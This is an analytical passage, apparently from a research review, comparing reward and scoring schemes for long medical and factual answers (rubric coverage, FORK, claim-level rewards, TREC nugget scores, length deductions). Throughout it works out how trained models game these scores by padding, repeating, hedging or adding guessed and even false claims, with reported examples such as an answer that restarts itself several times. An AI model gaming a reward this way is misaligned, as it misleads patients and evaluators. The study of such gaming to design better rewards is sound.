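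Mahmoud and colleagues checked their judges against experts only on criteria with positive points. Good agreement on such criteria does not show whether a grader can find faults. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* uses the term "omission blindness" for graders' failure to notice what a clinical note leaves out. If graders have the same weakness on HealthBench, they may fail to apply some penalties for omissions, which would weaken the incentive to write longer answers.

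A model can also avoid a penalty by being vague. Suppose a plainly stated dose has a 20% chance of earning 5 points and a 15% chance of losing 8. It loses 0.2 points on average, so the model scores better by leaving it out. If the model instead gives "a typical dose" and tells the patient to check with a doctor, the chance of earning the points might fall to 15% and the chance of the penalty to 5%, for an average gain of 0.35 points. A careful doctor might hedge in the same way, but the wording earns the same score whether or not the uncertainty is genuine, and the patient may still act on the wrong dose.

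### What a targeted penalty can catch

When physicians foresee a danger, a specific criterion can catch errors that a general check misses. In the study by Agnoli and colleagues, 93.4% of the overviews given a general check for factual errors passed it. But among overviews whose rubric named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% contained at least one such claim. An example is advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Even among overviews that passed the general check, 28% contained one of the named claims.

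The penalty can also reflect how serious the error is. An 8-point deduction lowers the example answer's score by 0.16, while one more unsupported claim lowers its precision by only 0.04. VeriScore might exclude the dangerous recommendation because it doesn't score advice, and a length deduction would be the same for any other sentence of that length.

Even so, incorrect statements may account for little of the total score. Of the accuracy points the overviews lost, 89% were for missing content and only 11% for incorrect statements. A model trained on this score could usually gain more by adding content than by removing mistakes.

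A stricter rule prevents useful content from making up for a dangerous error. *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from lung cancer guidelines, fails an answer outright if it contains a critical error, such as recommending a drug that the patient must not take. If a critical error set the example answer's score to zero, the sentence with a 20% chance of earning 5 points would be worth adding only if its risk of a critical error were below about 4%. The acceptable risk falls as the answer improves, because a critical error would then lose more points. But once an answer contains a critical error, further errors don't lower its score, just as they don't once a score has reached a floor.

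*IatroBench* (2026) rates harm from omissions (0 to 4) separately from harm from wrong statements (0 to 3). A complete refusal to help gets the worst score for omission, even if it says nothing dangerous. Separate ratings work well for reporting results, but to combine them into a single training reward, a developer would still have to decide how much risk of a dangerous statement to accept in exchange for a more complete answer.

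## Scoring each sentence for necessity and correctness

A rubric can subtract points only for faults that someone has listed. Ryu and colleagues instead check every sentence of the answer. In their reward, FORK, a sentence lowers precision unless it is necessary and everything it states is correct. FORK then combines precision with ordinary coverage.

### From sentences to a score

A language model first splits the answer into units of about one sentence each. It discards greetings, headings and bare transitions, and otherwise keeps the original wording, replacing pronouns only where a sentence would make no sense alone. A grader then marks the answer against the rubric's criteria as usual to measure coverage.

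For each criterion the answer meets, the grader lists every sentence that supplies something the criterion requires. Those sentences share one unit of credit equally, so each of K sentences gets 1/K. A sentence's total is the sum of its shares across all criteria, and a sentence that meets two criteria on its own gets 2. The points attached to a criterion don't affect credit at this stage, so a sentence gets as much for a minor detail worth 2 points as for an urgent warning sign worth 10.

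Next, the grader rereads the question and the answer, with each sentence's credit shown but without the rubric, and chooses a credit threshold for that answer. A sentence with at least that much credit counts as necessary, but a sentence with no credit never does. The instructions recommend a low threshold when the question calls for a list or a series of steps, because a good answer then uses many sentences to meet one criterion.

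Separately, the grader decides whether each sentence is correct, and a single false claim makes the whole sentence incorrect. Adding "may" or "often" doesn't protect a doubtful claim, because the instructions treat a hedged sentence as still asserting that the effect is real. Then

precision = (sentences that are both necessary and correct) / (all sentences),

and the reward is the F-beta score of this precision and the coverage, with β at 1 or 1.25 in the main experiments.

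### One point made three times

Suppose an answer has four sentences. Three tell the patient, in different words, to drink enough water, and the fourth lists the warning signs. The rubric has one criterion for each point, so the first three sentences get 0.33 each and the fourth gets 1.

If the grader sets the threshold at 0.5, only the fourth sentence is necessary and precision is 1/4, even though the patient needed to hear about water once. If it sets the threshold at 0.3, all four sentences are necessary and precision is 1 (assuming they are correct), so the repetition is not penalized. Both results are wrong because the answer needed two of its four sentences.

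The grading instructions add a step that isn't in the paper's formula. The grader compares the sentences that passed the threshold and removes any that only repeat an earlier one. With a threshold of 0.3, this removes the second and third sentences about water and gives a precision of 2/4. With a threshold of 0.5, it has no effect, because all three sentences have already failed.

Three sentences that each name a different warning sign for the same criterion would also get 0.33 each, although the patient needs all three. The credits are the same for a list and a repetition, so the result depends on how well the grader reads the answer.

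### When a new sentence raises the score

In the running example, 10 of the 20 sentences are both needed and correct, and the answer meets 5 of 10 criteria. Precision and coverage are both 0.5, and so is their F1. A 21st sentence changes the score as follows, if a sentence that meets a new criterion also passes the threshold:

| 21st sentence | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
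| Correct, meets a new criterion | 0.524 | 0.6 | 0.559 |
| False, but meets a new criterion | 0.476 | 0.6 | 0.531 |
| Correct, meets no criterion | 0.476 | 0.5 | 0.488 |
| False, meets no criterion | 0.476 | 0.5 | 0.488 |

An added sentence gains 0.059 if it is a correct hit and loses 0.012 if it misses, so it breaks even at a 17% chance of success. Under plain coverage, the break-even chance was zero. The first section estimated the chance of success at just under one in ten for a model trained on plain coverage, so the typical sentence added by such a model would lower a FORK score.

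The third row shows that a false sentence can raise the score, because coverage counts a criterion as met whether or not the sentence that meets it is true. If the criterion asks only for a starting dose, a wrong dose raises the score from 0.500 to 0.531. Adding a dose that is certain to be wrong raises the expected score if it has more than a 28% chance of meeting a criterion. A criterion that states the right dose would prevent this.

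The last two rows are equal because a sentence can fail only once. A harmless remark about the weather receives the same penalty as an instruction to take a dangerous dose, unless the rubric also has a criterion against the dangerous dose.

### What training with FORK changed

Ryu and colleagues, like Mahmoud and colleagues, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's medical prompts. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, graded the answers during training. GPT-5.4 did the final evaluation, using the rubric except when comparing the trained model's answers with the untrained model's.

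They compared FORK with the standard coverage reward and four attempts to fix it. The first, OnlineRubrics, is an earlier method that adds criteria throughout training by comparing the current model's answers with the untrained model's. The second adds two general criteria to every rubric, one for necessity and one for correctness. The third has a language model raise the weights of the absence-based criteria. The fourth, holistic preference, replaces the sum with the judgment of a grader that weighs coverage, correctness and necessity together and gives 1 if it prefers the new answer to the untrained model's, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise.

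| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Characters | Win rate | HealthBench coverage | HealthBench win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – | 13.4% | – |
| Standard coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% | 25.9% | 7.1% |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7% | 26.8% | 8,736 | 10.6% | 25.7% | 22.1% |
| Two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% | 26.1% | 18.5% |
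| Reweighted criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 9,106 | 8.5% | 25.7% | 6.3% |
| Holistic preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% | 22.8% | 71.6% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% | 25.2% | 74.1% |

The first four columns of figures are for RubricHub's medical test prompts, and the last two are for HealthBench. The standard reward had a win rate of 3.1%, but the paper's abstract reports a gain over the original reward from 10.6% to 68.0%. The 10.6% is OnlineRubrics' win rate.

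With FORK, answers were 62% shorter than with the standard reward, and coverage was 3.2 points lower. With β at 1.25, FORK lost no coverage, reaching 35.8% coverage and 49.0% precision with answers slightly less than half as long as those from the standard reward. One answer from the standard model shows that the extra length came from repetition. Asked whether allergies cause coughing, the model answered, signed off with "Stay well!" and its own name, and then started answering the same question again several times.

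After training with FORK, the model still wrote answers 45% longer than the untrained model's. GPT-5.4 rated them higher for completeness (5.73 against 4.83 out of 7) and safety (6.06 against 5.46), about the same for factual correctness (4.81 against 4.90), and lower for conciseness (4.49 against 5.58). The overall rating rose from 4.94 to 5.20, a modest gain given the 68% win rate.

Holistic preference came within three points of FORK's win rate on both test sets. That gap could be chance, since the results don't include the spread between training runs. The gap in coverage was larger, with 27.5% for holistic preference and 32.5% for FORK. A likely reason is that once all 16 answers in a group beat the untrained model's answer, they all score 1, so the more complete answers no longer earn a higher reward.

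On science prompts, FORK with β at 1.25 raised the win rate from 38.6% under the standard reward to 61.5%, and coverage fell by one point. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions, the win rate rose from 16.1% to 67.1%, but coverage fell from 64.4% to 58.9%, which makes the reward less suitable where readers want breadth.

### Why extra criteria barely shortened the answers

General criteria against padding are an older idea. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes models that learned to write an overview of the requested answer instead of the answer. The remedy was to add a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request "without excessive or off-topic information". Ryu and colleagues tested a version called the necessity criterion, which requires that every part be needed, with nothing repeated, padded or tangential.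 It shortened the answers by only 8%, and reweighting shortened them by 1%.

The arithmetic suggests why. Suppose the two general criteria are worth 5 points each, like the ten in the example rubric. The example answer contains both unneeded and false sentences, so it fails both criteria and scores 25/60, or 0.417. Adding a 21st sentence that meets a new criterion would raise the score to 0.5, and adding one that doesn't would leave it at 0.417, so the break-even probability is still zero. The model would have to delete every unneeded sentence to earn the 5 points for necessity, and deleting half of them would earn nothing.

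Giving the necessity criterion more weight doesn't help if all 16 answers in a GRPO group fail it, because it then can't affect which answer comes out ahead. Reweighting also started from a low base, since Mahmoud and colleagues found that absence-based criteria carried less than a tenth of the weight in these rubrics. This explanation is inferred from the formula, and nobody has measured how often whole groups failed the added criteria. But it fits the share of absence-based criteria that the model satisfied, which fell from 40.4% before training to 37.2% under the standard reward and 34.0% with the general criteria added, but rose to 42.9% under FORK with β at 1.25.

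The length limit may also have narrowed the gap between the standard reward and its repairs. Ryu and colleagues used a context of 2,000 tokens, and 9,195 characters of English is roughly that long, so many answers under the standard reward probably reached the limit.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also reports that reweighting did little. The score on physician-written criteria was 25.3 with new weights and 26.0 without them. Adding "failure clauses" worked better. In this method, each group of related criteria becomes a single requirement, and its final clause names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the credit for the whole group. An answer with that fault therefore loses much more credit than it would for failing one criterion among thirty. The full method scored 36.8, compared with 34.5 without the clauses, but its answers still averaged 9,800 characters, up from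 3,000 before training.

A variant of FORK gives the best evidence that the level of grading matters. The grader judges whether each sentence is necessary and correct, without matching sentences to criteria. These standards are nearly the same as those in the general criteria, but each unnecessary sentence now lowers the score slightly. The average answer shrank from 8,457 to 4,312 characters, and the win rate rose from 4.3% to 44.0%. The variant also replaces the weighted sum with F1, which may account for some of the difference.

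Ryu and colleagues tried two more variants, in which the grader checked each sentence for faults specific to the prompt. One used a list of faults fixed before training, and the other used a new list for each answer. Both produced answers of about 6,700 characters, longer than when the grader was simply asked whether each sentence was necessary. Like negative criteria, a list of specific faults leaves some out, even when the grader applies it to every sentence.

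### Changing the formula

As with F1@K, a higher β makes guesses cheaper. In the running example, the break-even probability falls from 17% at a β of 1 to 12% at 1.25 and 6% at 2. The trained models followed this pattern only in part:

| Combination | Coverage | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 26.2% | 55.3% | 32.8% |
| β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 37.5% |
| β = 1.25 | 35.8% | 49.0% | 38.6% |
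| β = 2 | 35.5% | 43.6% | 36.7% |

Weighting coverage more heavily, by going from 1.25 to 2, lowered precision by 5.4 points and did not increase coverage. The standard reward, which has no precision term, reached only 35.7% coverage, so there was perhaps little more to gain.

In the running example, where precision and coverage are equal, the simple average and F1 have almost the same break-even probability, 16% and 17%. The untrained model starts at 46.6% precision and 22.6% coverage, with about 18 sentences per answer and 26 criteria per rubric. With those figures and equal weights, a new sentence needs about a 12% chance of success to break even under F1 and about 27% under the simple average. F1 responds more to whichever of the two is lower, which here is coverage. Under the simple average, a model can reach high precision and leave coverage low, which is roughly what happened.

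Ryu and colleagues also tested the necessity judgments by deleting sentences from 40 answers by the untrained model (723 sentences in all), starting with the sentences judged unnecessary. FORK's method judged 51% of the sentences unnecessary, and coverage hardly fell until 40% were deleted. When the grader had judged necessity directly, coverage fell steadily from the start.

This test favors FORK, though. The method labels a sentence unnecessary when it contributes little to meeting the criteria, and the test then measures whether the answer still meets the criteria without those sentences. The test confirms that the matching works, but it doesn't measure whether a reader would miss the deleted sentences.

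### Where FORK can misjudge a sentence

The most serious weakness is that the instructions give no credit to a sentence that meets no criterion, and never count a sentence without credit as necessary. If the example answer adds a correct and important warning that the rubric's writer forgot, its score falls from 0.500 to 0.488, just as if it had added filler. Under plain coverage, the warning would not have changed the score. The experiments did not measure how often this happens in practice. An incomplete rubric plausibly does more harm under FORK than under coverage, because FORK penalizes the model for including material the rubric omits.

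FORK could also reward long sentences. In the example, six sentences are correct but unneeded. If the model joins each of them to a needed sentence with "and", the answer has 14 sentences instead of 20, and 10 of them still pass. Precision rises from 0.5 to 0.71 and F1 from 0.50 to 0.59, though the content is the same. A program that splits sentences into clauses would limit this effect, and the rule that one false claim makes a whole sentence fail already limits it.

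It is again an inference that the trained model exploits this, but one experiment is consistent with it. Ryu and colleagues used the direct question about necessity and treated each line of the answer, instead of each sentence, as one unit, which left more room for padding inside each unit. Answers grew from 4,312 to 5,775 characters, and the win rate fell from 44.0% to 37.8%.

Graders also disagree about what is necessary. Before training, Ryu and colleagues compared five candidate graders with the majority view of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 on 40 answers. The grader they chose had a correlation of 0.703 on correctness but only 0.534 on necessity, and no candidate exceeded 0.575 on necessity. They therefore derived necessity from the criteria instead. Agreement was higher on two steps of this replacement method, at 0.719 for judging whether an answer meets a criterion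 and 0.760 for setting the threshold. They did not report a figure for the step between these two, matching sentences to criteria.

The evaluation also uses the direct question about necessity, and GPT-5.4's answers to it produce the precision figures in the results. The paper does not report how well GPT-5.4 agrees with other judges or with people on this question, and no people compared the long-form answers.

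The win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. The main figures use instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues, which favor a short, accurate answer over a long one with several errors. FORK's win rate on the medical prompts rose from 68.0% to 84.8% under a second set of instructions, which Ryu and colleagues count as a sign of robustness. But the variant with a fixed list of faults overtook it, rising from 20.7% to 88.6%. FORK beats the untrained model under both sets of instructions, but its lead over the other precision-based rewards is much less certain.

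### Claim-level rewards for clinical notes

FORK needs a rubric to decide what is necessary, but some tasks come with a source that shows this, such as the conversation a doctor's note should summarize. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to extract the clinical facts from each conversation in advance. Recall is the share of those facts that the note contains, and precision is the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports. The reward is the F1 score of the two, multiplied by 10.

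This measure of precision doesn't test whether a claim is necessary. A trivial claim that the conversation supports counts in the note's favor, whereas FORK would count it against the note unless it met a criterion. The amount of information in the conversation limits the incentive to pad, and the trained model doesn't seem to have padded its notes. Jhaveri and colleagues split 1,000 conversations between training and testing, and report that training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised precision from 0.844 to 0.899 and recall from 0.646 to 0.692. On a second collection of conversations, GPT-5 chose the trained model's notes over the original model's more often for completeness and brevity, and rated the two about equally for factuality.

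In one version, any note with an F1 below 0.6 gets a reward of zero. Training with this cutoff reached nearly the same F1 in two passes through the data instead of three. But the reward drops sharply at the cutoff, and further errors below it don't change the reward. For example, a note with 16 supported claims out of 20 and half of the conversation's facts has an F1 of 0.615. Adding one unsupported claim lowers the F1 to 0.604, and adding a second lowers it to 0.593, which reduces the reward to zero.

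### Partial credit for true details outside the reference

Video captions pose a problem closer to FORK's, because a reference caption lists much of what matters in a video but never everything. In *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) therefore give full credit to a claim that the video supports and that matches the reference, half credit to one that the video supports but the reference lacks, and no credit to an unsupported claim.

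Suppose a caption makes 20 claims. The video supports 16 of them, and 10 of those 16 also match claims in a 20-claim reference. The other 6 supported claims earn half credit each. If we ignore the categories into which the researchers sort claims, precision is (10 + 0.5 × 6)/20, or 0.65. Recall adds the half credits to both the numerator and the denominator, which gives (10 + 3)/(20 + 3), or 0.57. The number of extra details that can earn this recall credit is capped at the number of reference claims the caption misses, here 10. The researchers found that without such a cap, the model could raise recall by adding true but redundant details.

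The reward is a weighted average, 0.7 times precision plus 0.3 times recall, rather than an F1. The caption scores 0.625. A 21st claim that matches the reference adds 0.025, a false one subtracts 0.022, and a true detail from outside the reference subtracts 0.002. In FORK, the true detail and the false one would lower the score equally. Half credit could soften FORK's treatment of the forgotten warning, but adding obvious facts would then barely lower the score. Gao and colleagues guard against that by deducting up to 0.2 from captions that make more than one and a half times as many claims as the reference.

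On DREAM-1K, a benchmark that compares the events in a caption with those in a reference, a reward based on ordinary claim-level precision and recall gave an F1 of 38.8. The full reward gave 41.4, with precision up from 42.0 to 48.2 and recall almost unchanged. Each figure comes from a single training run. The half credits may not account for all of the gain, because the full reward also includes a deduction for too many claims, and the description of the simpler reward doesn't mention one.

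## Dividing by length

FORK and the claim-based scores need a grader to split an answer into parts and judge each one. Length is much easier to measure, because a program can just count characters. Some scores therefore divide a measure of an answer's content by its length.

This approach predates large language models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation of search and question-answering systems. In 2003, TREC added questions such as "Who is Vlad the Impaler?", which call for a collection of facts instead of a single name or date.

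### Why TREC counted characters

Voorhees's *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* describes the trial that produced TREC's score. Six research groups submitted eight sets of answers to 25 questions. For each question, a human assessor listed the relevant facts, which TREC calls nuggets, and marked as vital those that a good definition must contain. The rest were acceptable but optional. The assessor then marked which listed facts appeared in each answer, whatever the wording, and counted a repeated fact only once.

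These marks are enough to calculate recall. Precision also requires the total number of facts in the answer, and assessors in an earlier test found them too hard to count. Voorhees gives the example of a fragment saying that someone "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'", which could be one fact or several.

TREC used length instead. It allowed an answer 100 characters, not counting spaces, for each listed fact it contained. If an answer is L characters long and contains v of the V vital facts and a acceptable ones, then

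recall = v/V

allowance = 100 × (v + a)

precision = 1 if L is within the allowance, and allowance/L otherwise.

The final score is the F-beta of this precision and recall.

One system answered "Who is Christopher Reeve?" with five fragments that contained two of the three vital facts and one acceptable fact. Its recall is 2/3 and its allowance is 300 characters. Precision falls below 1 only when an answer exceeds its allowance. The fragments total about 170 characters, so precision is 1, even though two of them, including the one about "Rear Window", contain no listed fact.

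### How much the length charge matters

In the trial, β was 5, which makes recall five times as important as precision. Voorhees calls the value arbitrary, but says it reflects how much assessors emphasized content and how crudely length measures precision. *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2006) reports that TREC used 5 in 2003 and 3 in the next two years. Voorhees states the new value in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* but gives no reason for the change.

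Suppose the ten criteria in the running example are vital facts, and the answer contains five of them in 2,000 characters. Its allowance is 500 characters, so precision is 0.25 and recall is 0.5. For an answer over its allowance that contains no acceptable facts, the score simplifies to

(1 + β²)v / (β²V + L/100).

This is the F-beta formula from the section on F1@K, with V as the target and every 100 characters counted as one claim. Adding 100 characters with probability q of containing a new vital fact raises the expected score when

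q > v/(β²V + L/100).

The table applies this to the example. The last column gives the length at which an answer with all ten vital facts would score no better than the example answer, which has five:

| β | Example answer's score | Break-even probability | Length with all ten facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.48 | 1.9% | 29,000 characters |
| 3 | 0.45 | 4.5% | 13,000 characters |
| 1 | 0.33 | 16.7% | 5,000 characters |
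| 0 | 0.25 | 25% | 4,000 characters |

The first section's estimate was that just under one in ten of the sentences added by a model trained on coverage met a new criterion. At that rate, adding sentences would still raise the expected score with β at 5 or 3, but not with β at 1. Whether the length penalty discourages padding therefore depends on β, the weight on recall.

Acceptable facts can also raise the score, although Voorhees wanted systems to be neither rewarded nor penalized for including them. They don't count toward recall, but each one adds 100 characters to the allowance. If the 21st sentence of the example answer contains an acceptable fact, precision rises from 0.25 to 600/2,100, or 0.29. With β at 1, the score rises from 0.33 to 0.36. An answer over its allowance can therefore gain from adding acceptable facts, as long as each is stated briefly.

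An answer with no vital facts scores zero at any length, so adding text to it can't lower its score. For the F-16 fighter plane, the only vital fact was that the first ones were built in 1974, and a system that missed it scored zero whatever else it reported. Lin and Demner-Fushman found that the median score was zero on 22 of 50 questions in 2003, 41 of 64 in 2004 and 44 of 75 in 2005.

They proposed asking several assessors which facts are vital and weighting each fact by the number who say it is, without changing the length allowance. TREC tried this in 2006. Dang and Lin (2007), in *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions*, report that in 16.4% of cases, the weighted score was above zero although a single assessor's labels gave zero. Extra text could now lower the scores of those answers.

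### Comparison with assessors' judgments

In the 2003 trial, two assessors judged each question: the person who wrote it and one other. Before listing any facts, they rated each answer from 0 to 10 for content and for organization, so the formula's scores can be compared with their general impressions.

Of the 28 possible pairs of the eight systems, the F-score ranked only two in the opposite order from the question writers' ratings, and three in the opposite order from the second assessors' ranking. Voorhees concludes that length, though crude, is good enough for the score to match assessors' opinions of quality.

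But with β at 5, the score depends mostly on recall, so this agreement is weak evidence about the length penalty. Answers from the two systems the assessors liked best averaged 936 and 1,121 characters, while those from the two they liked least averaged 34 and 85. The system with the longest answers, at 1,237 characters, came fifth in one ranking and sixth in the other, so the assessors weren't simply rewarding length.

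Voorhees also gives the rankings for two settings that put more weight on precision. Both put a terse system, with answers of 165 characters, first and the system with the longest answers last. One setting reverses eight of the 28 pairs in the question writers' ranking and the other reverses nine, compared with two when β is 5. The score therefore matched the assessors best when length counted least. The trial offers no support for a heavier length penalty, though eight systems are too few to be conclusive and the assessors' own ratings gave much more weight to content than to organization.

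### What long answers earned in TREC 2003

In the first full evaluation, the length penalty did little to discourage long answers. The three highest scores came from BBN Technologies, a research company, whose best system scored 0.555. *TREC2003 QA at BBN*, by Xu, Licuanan and Weischedel, describes software that extracted phrases about the subject, ranked them and removed duplicates, stopping at roughly 4,000 characters.

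The same team also submitted a much simpler baseline. It copied every sentence that mentioned the subject from the 1,000 documents that a search had ranked highest. It skipped a sentence if more than 70% of its words had already appeared, and stopped after about 4,000 characters. Xu and colleagues say they chose this large limit because the score favored recall. The baseline scored 0.49, higher than every system except BBN's own three.

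The gap between the baseline and BBN's best system may be due to chance. Voorhees reports that, with 50 questions, two systems' scores had to differ by 0.1 for 95% confidence that the difference was real. The baseline's lead over the median score of 0.192 was much larger.

Xu and colleagues suggest that question-answering systems may have been so immature that copying sentences was competitive, or that the score may have overrated long answers by giving too much weight to recall. The formula supports the second explanation. With β at 5, doubling the example answer to 4,000 characters without adding any vital facts lowers its score only from 0.48 to 0.45. If the twenty new sentences contain just one new vital fact, the score rises to 0.54.

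The team also calculated that its best system, which scored 0.555, would have scored 0.614 with perfect precision on every question and 0.797 with perfect recall. A developer in that position would gain far more by finding more facts than by cutting text.

Hildebrandt, Katz and Lin (2004) report in *Answering Definition Questions Using Multiple Knowledge Sources* that BBN's best system averaged 2,059 characters per answer, while theirs averaged 620. Their system scored 0.309 and placed eighth of 25 groups, and only two other entries in the top ten had shorter answers. The systems differed in many ways besides length, so the comparison doesn't show what BBN would have scored with shorter answers. The success of the sentence-copying baseline is stronger evidence that the score favored long answers.

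### Dividing by length alone

A simpler score divides the number of criteria an answer meets by its length in characters or tokens. The example answer meets five criteria in 2,000 characters, for a density of 2.5 criteria per 1,000 characters. Adding m characters with probability q of meeting a new criterion raises the expected density when

(5 + q)/(2,000 + m) > 5/2,000, which simplifies to q > m/400.

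A 100-character sentence therefore needs more than a 25% chance of success. The table's row for a β of 0 has the same threshold, because without recall, TREC's score is 100 times the density when the answer exceeds its allowance.

Unlike TREC's score, plain division by length rewards cuts until only the answer's densest item is left. Suppose five of the answer's sentences meet one criterion each and the other fifteen meet none. Deleting those fifteen raises the density from 2.5 to 10. Adding another sentence of the same length would then lower the expected density unless it was certain to meet another criterion. If one of the five remaining sentences is shorter than the others, deleting the other four raises the density again.

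If answers are scored by points per character, the item with the highest score may not be the most important one. A 10-point warning that takes 200 characters earns 50 points per 1,000 characters, while a 2-point detail that takes 30 characters earns about 67. The highest-scoring answer would give the detail and omit the warning.

Very short answers could also distort training with GRPO. Suppose 15 of the 16 answers in a group have a density of 2.5 and the last meets one criterion in 20 characters, for a density of 50. After GRPO divides by the spread of scores in the group, the short answer is 3.9 standard deviations above the mean and the other 15 are 0.3 below it. If the full answers had densities between 1.5 and 3.5, the best and worst of them would differ by only about 0.2 standard deviations. The model would learn to write the short answer but would learn very little about what makes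 a full answer good.

TREC's allowance avoids this problem because precision can't rise above 1. An answer that gives one vital fact in 20 characters has the same precision as an answer that gives it in 100 characters, and it still has low recall.

The 2003 trial gives a rough idea of how plain division would rank real answers. Voorhees doesn't report how many facts each system found, but the F-score with β at 5 is an approximate substitute because it depends mainly on recall. Dividing each system's average score by its average length ranks the eight systems exactly from shortest to longest. This ranking reverses 22 of the 28 pairs in the question writers' ranking. The system in first place returned a single 34-character snippet, and the question writers' ratings had put it last. Length decided the ranking because the systems' lengths differed by a factor of 37 and their scores by a factor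 of only about two. A density score may be more reasonable for comparing answers of similar length, since the denominator then changes little.

### A fixed limit

TREC's recent evaluation of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes answers from documents found by a search, limits the length of answers instead of penalizing it. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2024 edition, which had 301 questions from the logs of the Bing search engine and allowed answers of up to 400 words. The main score was the share of vital facts that the answer fully stated, with no penalty for other content. The organizers separately assessed whether the cited documents supported the answer.

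A limit removes the advantage of answers like BBN's, because no system can raise its recall by adding thousands of characters. It also makes scores easier to compare than a formula that requires the reader to know the value of β. Below the limit, though, the score is just coverage and the break-even probability is zero, so a system that has written 250 words can use the other 150 for guesses without risking a lower score.

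The automatic method listed 18.7 facts per question on average and labeled 72.5% of them, or about 14, as vital. Answers therefore had room for nearly 30 words per vital fact, while the listed facts averaged only about seven tokens. Yet the automatic grader marked only 25.5% of all the listed facts as fully stated in the answers.

*Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an answer that GPT-4o wrote about the part African rulers played in the Atlantic slave trade. The last 40 of its roughly 340 words repeat earlier points. The answer never states that rulers waged wars to capture more slaves, which was on the automatic list of vital facts. The closing summary didn't lower the score, but using the same space for a new point could have raised it.

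When an answer reaches the limit, a new sentence has to replace an old one. Four hundred English words contain roughly 2,000 characters without spaces, so the example answer would be close to the limit. If five of its sentences meet one criterion each, the other fifteen add nothing to the score, and replacing any of them with a guess raises the expected score. At least five of those fifteen are correct and contain something the reader needs, because the answer has ten such sentences.

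When an answer has reached the length limit, the model has a reason to prefer sentences that earn many points per character, as it does when the score is divided by length. But under a limit, the model keeps adding such sentences until the space runs out, whereas division rewards it for stopping after the first. This may be why halving the maximum length helped so little in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

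The size of the limit matters, as a fixed K does in F1@K, because different questions need answers of different lengths. Four hundred words may be too many for a question about a store's return policy and too few for one about the causes of a war.

### What the model leaves out

All these scores can reward very terse wording, because a grader may accept a fact stated in only a few words. In the Christopher Reeve example, "actor" is enough for a vital fact. Under plain division, that word earns twenty times as much credit per character as a 100-character sentence explaining who he was. TREC's allowance removes the incentive to shorten answers that already fit within it, but in longer answers every deleted character raises precision.

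Such compression makes answers harder to read. Hildebrandt and colleagues found that many of the short phrases their software extracted seemed odd without context, so they expanded each one to 100 characters. They give readability as the reason, though 100 characters is also exactly what TREC allowed per fact. A score with a smaller allowance would have penalized the added context.

Dividing by length can penalize explanations because they often support a fact without adding another that earns credit. A patient may need two sentences on why a drug must be stopped gradually, but if the only criterion is that the answer advise against stopping suddenly, those sentences add length without earning credit. More demanding criteria, such as science rubrics that require a derivation, reduce this problem somewhat by rewarding the model for keeping such material.

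Caveats have the same problem, and removing them can make an answer unsafe. Suppose the example answer advises taking ibuprofen with food "unless you have kidney disease or take a blood thinner". If no criterion mentions these exceptions, deleting the roughly 45 characters raises the answer's density by about 2%. With TREC's formula, the answer's score rises by about 1.5% when β is 1 and by less than 0.2% when β is 5. Under a fixed length limit, the deletion makes room for part of another guess.

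The length penalty treats this deletion the same as the removal of a greeting. It also treats a false sentence like a true one of the same length, unless the sentence affects which listed facts the answer contains. In the example, a wrong dose that meets no criterion lowers the score as much as an equally long correct explanation that meets none.

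## Subtracting points for length

Dividing by length makes the penalty for a new sentence depend on the rest of the answer. A developer can instead subtract a fixed number of points for every extra character, so that a sentence of a given length lowers the score by the same amount in any answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) applies this rule to HealthBench, the benchmark with negative criteria described earlier, and to three related benchmarks.

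OpenAI acknowledges that a longer answer may score higher because it contains valuable information, not just because it has more chances to meet a criterion. Character count is the deduction's only basis for separating these two cases.

### How OpenAI chose the deduction

To measure what length is worth, OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings, which make the same model write more or less, and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of this line is roughly the number of points that extra text earned on average. The adjustment takes the same number of points away:

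adjusted score = raw score − d × (L − 2,000)/500

L is the length of the answer in characters, d is the deduction per 500 characters, and scores run from 0 to 100. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its raw score, a longer one loses points, and a shorter one gains them.

Each benchmark has its own d. HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that physicians agreed were important. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe HealthBench Professional as 525 cases selected from 15,079 conversations with clinicians. The last three columns of the table apply each deduction to the running example, where a criterion is worth 5 of 50 points, or 10 on a scale of 0 to 100:

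| Benchmark | Deduction per 500 characters | Cost of a 100-character sentence | Break-even probability | Bonus for an empty answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 2.99 | 0.60 | 6.0% | 12.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | 0.78 | 7.8% | 15.7 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | 0.29 | 2.9% | 5.9 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.4% | 0.8 |

Longer answers raise scores the most on HealthBench Hard, probably because models miss more criteria there that extra text could meet. On HealthBench Consensus, OpenAI's recent models already score about 95, so longer answers can add little.

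### When a sentence is worth its cost

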